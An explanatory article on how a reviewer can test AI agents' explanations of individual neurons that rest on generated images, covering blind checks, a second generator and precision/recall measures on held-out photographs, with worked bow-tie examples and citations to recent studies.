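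The researchers ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twins and took the 15 that activated each neuron most and the 15 that activated it least. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for these photographs, then used only the captions to describe what the neuron seemed to respond to. Imagen 4.0 generated new pictures from the description, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them. The researchers also shifted, rotated and resized each picture to find the version with the strongest effect.

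Gemini never revised a description after seeing the results, so it could not adapt the description to how Imagen tends to generate images. This gives the test a major advantage over one in which the agent has already used the generator.

In both V4 and V1, 96.1% of neurons had a generated picture with a higher predicted response than 95% of photographs. When the researchers shifted, rotated and resized random photographs in the same way, only 8.8% of V4 neurons and 8.1% of V1 neurons reached that level. With pictures meant to suppress a neuron, 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested fell below the 5th percentile, compared with 13.3% for random photographs. In V1 the figures were 56.6% and 23.5%. The researchers suggest the features that suppress V1 neurons may be hard to put into words or hard for Imagen to generate.

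The comparison with random photographs may favor the generated pictures, because the main figures use the best generated picture for each neuron. By definition, 5% of photographs exceed the 95th percentile, so the best of ten random photographs would exceed it for about 40% of neurons, even without shifting or resizing. The reported 8–9% is too low for a best-of-ten comparison. But an unfair comparison can't explain the whole result. In V4, 84.4% of neurons had a generated picture above the 99th percentile, while the best of ten random photographs would exceed it for only about 10%.

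Lad and colleagues also warn that the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network behind the V4 twin overlap heavily with ImageNet, the source of their photographs. Gemini can probably describe a feature that is common in ImageNet, Imagen can draw it and the twin can predict responses to it. The models might therefore agree with one another even where they are wrong about the monkey's neural responses. The researchers say the success rates may not hold for other kinds of images, and they have not yet shown the generated pictures to an animal.

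Someone studying an artificial network can run the network itself, so they don't need a twin of it. But the language model, the image generator and the network under study may still have learned from similar pictures. Deriving labels from photographs prevents an agent from fitting them to the generator, but it doesn't make the generator's images an independent test of those labels.

The random photographs show how often an unrelated photograph produces an extreme response, but not how often an unrelated picture from Imagen does. The researchers could add this control with little extra work by testing each neuron on pictures generated for other neurons. If Imagen's pictures of eyes activated a neuron described as responding to eyes, but its pictures of fences and feathers didn't, Imagen's general style probably wouldn't be the cause.

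## How can a reviewer test an explanation that rests on generated images?

A reviewer can test such an explanation in five steps. The easiest steps come first, because an explanation that fails them may not be worth testing further.

| Step | What it can rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the images it covers | A claim that shifts to fit the results | A few minutes |
| Inspect every image the agent made | A few lucky images that pass for typical ones | An hour or less |
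| Check the content without seeing the activations | Images that don't show the concept | About 50 cents for 60 images |
| Repeat with a second generator | An effect that only one generator produces | A few dozen new images |
| Test on photographs the agent never saw | A label that fails on photographs or explains few of the unit's strong responses | From about $1 to $600 per label |

Comparing the agent's label with a human expert's is a poor substitute for these tests. The expert can be wrong too, and Haklay and colleagues warn that such comparisons can hide an agent's reliance on superficial cues.

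### Stating the claim

Before running new tests, the reviewer should establish exactly what the explanation claims and write down what result would count against it. "This unit responds to bow ties" could mean that most bow ties strongly activate the unit, or that most images that strongly activate it contain bow ties. The claim could also be about photographs in general or only about images generated by Stable Diffusion.

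A testable version would be "In photographs like those in ImageNet, at least half of those that show a bow tie are among the 1% that activate the unit most." The reviewer also has to define "bow tie", for example by deciding whether a ribbon in someone's hair or a bow tie printed on a T-shirt counts. Otherwise, if many bow ties don't activate the unit, a defender of the label can say that it meant only large, dark ones.

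### Inspecting every image

The reviewer needs the full log of prompts, images and activations, preferably one saved automatically by the software. Suppose an agent made 60 images and its report shows three. The reviewer should count how many of the 60 were meant to show bow ties and how many of those activated the unit strongly. Equally important are images without bow ties that activated it strongly and ideas the agent tried once and dropped, such as a scarf. For edits, the log should include the image before each edit and the results of some irrelevant edits, such as adding a wristwatch.

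If there is no log of the agent's tests, the reviewer should assume that someone picked the images presented as evidence for their high activations, and should generate new ones from the same prompts. Even from a complete log, the reviewer can't tell how the unit would have responded in tests the agent never ran.

### Checking content blind

Next, someone who can't see the activations, the prompt or the agent's label should check what each image shows. Someone who knows that a picture is meant to show a bow tie, and that it activated the unit strongly, may well mistake a dark smudge under the chin for a bow tie. To hide the hypothesis, the reviewer can mix the agent's images with images made for other units and ask the same questions about all of them.

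The evidence for blinding is fairly consistent, though it comes from other tasks. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which people judged trivia statements, some shown with a photograph of their subject. People judged the statements with photographs true more often, even though a photograph of macadamia nuts, for example, is no evidence that they belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. Not every kind of picture has this effect. Early work suggested that brain images make neuroscience articles more convincing, but a large replication found little or no evidence of this.

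People also like explanations for reasons that have little to do with whether they help predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 students predict classifiers' outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. The students' ratings didn't predict how much the explanations helped. One kind, which combined the other four, got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. The study was small, and its classifiers handled text and tables rather than images.

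Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with decisions in a larger experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They showed 320 people an AI's predictions about strangers' incomes or students' grades. Written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions were no more accurate overall. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), some participants first predicted a model's answer correctly, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading a plausible explanation. The forced-choice studies also found that people's confidence can be a poor guide to their accuracy.

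A vision-language model could do the checking instead, but it shouldn't see the agent's reasoning either. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7% when a plausible justification was included. They also rejected fewer right answers, so the justifications mainly made them more lenient. However, two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. Warning the models to be careful gave only limited protection, so it is safer to hide the agent's reasoning, which is easy to do.

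None of these experiments measured how well people or models check an agent's images. But blinding costs so little that the case for it doesn't need to be very strong. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid online workers 6 cents to check 15 images for a concept. At that rate, two people can check 60 images for 48 cents. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so the reviewer should look again at any image on which the two people disagree.

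The reviewer should leave out every image that fails the check, whatever its activation. If the reviewer looks for faults only in the images with low activations, the average activation for "bow ties" will go up even if the unit doesn't respond to bow ties.

### Repeating with a second generator

The reviewer can write prompts for, say, ten pictures of people in bow ties and ten of similar people without them, and run the prompts through a generator that the agent didn't use. The pictures without bow ties should include close alternatives, such as scarves, neckties and buttoned collars.

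Testing a concept against close alternatives can greatly change the result. In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) tested which brain regions respond to which of 260 visual concepts. The team includes two of MAIA's developers, and its system, BrainTRACE, runs experiments much like an agent's. It generates pictures of a concept, pictures of related things, and edited pictures with the concept removed. A vision-language model checks their content before a second model predicts the brain's response to them.

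BrainTRACE compares a region's response to pictures of a concept with its response to the related and edited pictures that activate it most. About 70% of the regions chosen only for their strong response to a concept failed this comparison. Of the regions chosen using the comparison itself, 23% failed on new pictures. The test is strict because it sets typical pictures of the concept against the strongest of many alternatives, so some of the regions that failed might still prefer their concept on average. But a strong response to a concept was not enough to show that a region was specific to it.

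BrainTRACE's remaining failures often involved broad properties such as sky, reflections and lighting contrast. In many of these failures, the comparison pictures, which were supposed to lack the concept, still showed it despite the automatic check. The person doing the blind check should therefore see the comparison pictures too.

If bow ties raise the unit's activation in the first generator's pictures but not in the second's, and the blind check shows that the second generator drew them well, the unit may be responding to something peculiar to the first generator's pictures. If the effect appears with both generators, it is probably not caused by an artifact of one of them, though the two may share biases. A reviewer with access to the whole network could also run Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer similarity check on pictures from each generator.

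### Two measures on photographs

The last step is to test the explanation on photographs that the agent never saw, drawn from the unit's whole range of activations. The agent's exemplars all come from the very top of that range, so they can't show how many photographs of bow ties fail to activate the unit.

Let C be the set of photographs that contain the concept and A the set that activate the unit strongly, for example the top 1%. Two measures compare them:

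first share = (photographs in both A and C) / (photographs in C)

second share = (photographs in both A and C) / (photographs in A)

A reviewer can measure the share of images containing the concept that produce a strong response from the unit, and the share of images producing a strong response that contain the concept. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) call the first share precision and the second recall. Other researchers swap the two names, so a reviewer should say which share they mean.

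Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give a simple example of why both are necessary. A unit activates for pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label, "pet", scores 100% on both shares. The label "dog" also has a first share of 100%, because every dog activates the unit, but its second share is 67% because it misses the cat. The label "animal" has a second share of 100%, but its first share is only 50% because three of the six animals don't activate the unit. Measuring only one share would therefore leave "pet" tied with either "dog" or "animal".

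The researchers then tested 18 measures on units in vision and language models. To imitate an explanation that is too narrow, they randomly deleted half of the labels that marked where a concept appeared. A good measure should fall, but the first share fell for only 46% of units. To imitate an explanation that is too broad, they added false labels until the concept covered twice as many inputs. The second share never fell. Only five measures passed both tests, including correlation and *intersection over union*, the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either.

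MAIA's evaluation used a difference between average activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a closely related score, and deleting half of the labels lowered it for only about 60% of units. This is a further reason to doubt that MAIA's evaluation would catch labels that are too narrow.

Tests that use only generated images tend to have the same weakness. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, for example, measures only the first share, using generated images instead of photographs, and acknowledges that the generator's training data may influence the result.

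### The bow tie unit on 50,000 photographs

Suppose the reviewer runs 50,000 new photographs through the network. The top 1% by activation is 500 photographs. Bow ties appear in 125 of the 50,000, and 75 of those are in the top 500.

first share = 75/125 = 60%

second share = 75/500 = 15%

Sixty percent of the photographs with bow ties are in the top 1%. Only about 1% would be if bow ties made no difference, so the label "responds to bow ties" is true. But 425 of the top 500 photographs contain no bow tie, so the label leaves 85% of the unit's strong responses unexplained.

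A rough 95% confidence interval for a share p, measured on n photographs, is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The intervals are 51–69% for the first share and 12–18% for the second. They are calculated as if the photographs were a random sample of the kind the claim is about, and they don't account for labelling mistakes. The second share would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

The reviewer should then look at the other 425 photographs in the top 500. Suppose many show scarves and neckties, and the broader label "something tied around the neck" fits 800 of the 50,000 photographs, 400 of them in the top 500. Then 50% of the photographs that fit the label are in the top 500, slightly lower than for bow ties, but the label fits 80% of the top 500. Intersection over union rises from 75/550, or 14%, to 400/900, or 44%. The broader label is much better, but the reviewer found it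 by looking at these photographs and should confirm it on new ones.

The 1% cutoff is arbitrary, so it helps to check where the other 50 bow-tie photographs rank. If most rank just below the top 500, the unit responds to nearly all bow ties. If they are spread evenly over the rest of the ranking, 40% of bow ties have no apparent effect.

Correlation needs no cutoff because it uses every activation. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well units' activations on ImageNet photographs correlated with the presence of the concepts in the units' labels. They tested five methods on 200 units from two networks. A version of MAIA that used GPT-4o had an average correlation of 0.12. The best method, Linear Explanations, which picks concepts from a fixed list and tries to fit the whole range of activations, averaged 0.19. The researchers think MAIA did worse partly because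 it focuses on the strongest responses, which makes its labels too specific.

The comparison may slightly favor Linear Explanations, because the version tested was trained using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and the researchers also used SigLIP in the scoring. But Linear Explanations still came first on both networks when the researchers combined the workers' answers without SigLIP.

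### Labelling enough photographs

The second share is cheap to measure because it needs labels only for the 500 strongly activating photographs. At 0.4 cents per answer, having two people label each one costs $4. The first share is harder to measure because someone has to find the bow ties among all 50,000 photographs, and three answers for each would cost $600. ImageNet's own labels aren't enough, because they name only one object per photograph and would miss the bow tie in a photograph labelled "groom".

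Even $600 might not be enough, because the rarer a concept is, the more the mistakes outnumber the real examples. If workers are wrong 13% of the time, one worker who labels everything will correctly find about 109 of the 125 bow ties but will also report about 6,500 that aren't there. If three workers make independent mistakes and the majority decides, about 2,300 false bow ties remain.

To avoid this, Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to estimate which photographs contain the concept. They then oversampled photographs likely to affect the correlation, such as those that activate the unit strongly and probably show a bow tie. To avoid biasing the estimated correlation, they gave less weight to photographs that were more likely to be sampled. They also combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimates, so a single mistaken "yes" on a picture of a flamingo had little effect.

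With 90 photographs and two workers for each, this cost 72 cents per explanation. In a trial on five units with clear concepts, the estimated correlation was typically within about 12% of the true value. The same kind of sampling could estimate the two shares. It would be less reliable for concepts that SigLIP recognizes poorly, because the few photographs that show them would rarely enter the sample.

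### When the concept is too rare

Some labels describe things that photographs rarely show, such as MAIA's horse with antelope horns. Suppose three of the 50,000 photographs show something like it and all three are in the top 500. The first share is then 100%, but with only three photographs the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 100%. To estimate a first share near 60% to within 10 percentage points, the reviewer would need about 90 photographs of the concept.

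The second share is still informative. It is 3/500, or 0.6%, so horned horses don't explain the unit's strong responses to ordinary photographs.

The reviewer could search a larger collection for photographs of the concept, or take some of a horse in a costume. These photographs would help estimate the first share but not the second, because they no longer show how common the concept is. The reviewer could also test a broader label, such as "animals with horns", that fits enough photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring the first share on generated images and the second on existing ones. This is a reasonable compromise as long as the reviewer reports where each figure came from.

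If no photographs are available, the reviewer has to limit the conclusion to the images tested. For example, the reviewer could write, "In pictures from two generators, adding antelope horns to a horse raises this unit's activation." That result doesn't establish that the unit detects horned horses in photographs, and it doesn't provide an estimate of how strongly the unit would respond to one.

BrainTRACE has a similar rule. When brain recordings cover too few photographs of a concept, Golbari and colleagues treat a strong result on generated pictures as promising but insufficiently validated, and the system proposes pictures for a new experiment. They treat a weak result as inconclusive rather than negative, which is sensible because the generator may draw the concept badly.

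### Faults in natural exemplars

Natural exemplars, which a reviewer might prefer to generated images, can also mislead. They show only the extreme top of the unit's activation range, and Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that someone can manipulate a network so that its most strongly activating images lead to a different interpretation.

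Adding photographs that weakly activate the unit helps with the first problem. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Terra guess which of two similar bird photographs activated a feature more. For features of the vision model DINOv3, it was right 66.3% of the time after seeing only strongly activating photographs, and 73.0% after also seeing weakly activating ones. People might benefit more or less than GPT-5.6-Terra did.

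Exemplars also fail to separate visual traits that occur together. One feature's top photographs showed birds with pale tails, which left it unclear whether the tail's color, its pose or the bird's flight mattered. Gu and colleagues increased the feature's value in the network's internal representation of a photograph and decoded the result into a new image. The tail turned whiter, which suggested that color was what mattered. When GPT-5.6-Terra saw such images along with both kinds of photograph, its accuracy on the birds rose slightly further, to 74.8%. But the decoded images aren't fully reliable, since changing a single feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

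The two shares have the same weakness as exemplars, because they measure which things occur together, not what causes the response. Suppose that 100 of the 125 people in bow ties also wear suits, and that 72 of those 100 photographs are in the top 500, compared with three of the 25 without suits. The first share is then 72% with a suit and 12% without one, so the suit may matter more than the tie. Because the second group has only 25 photographs, the reviewer should check this by adding bow ties to photographs of people in T-shirts. If the activation barely changes, and the blind check confirms that the ties are there, "bow ties" is probably the wrong explanation, even though 60% of the photographs with bow ties are in the top 500.
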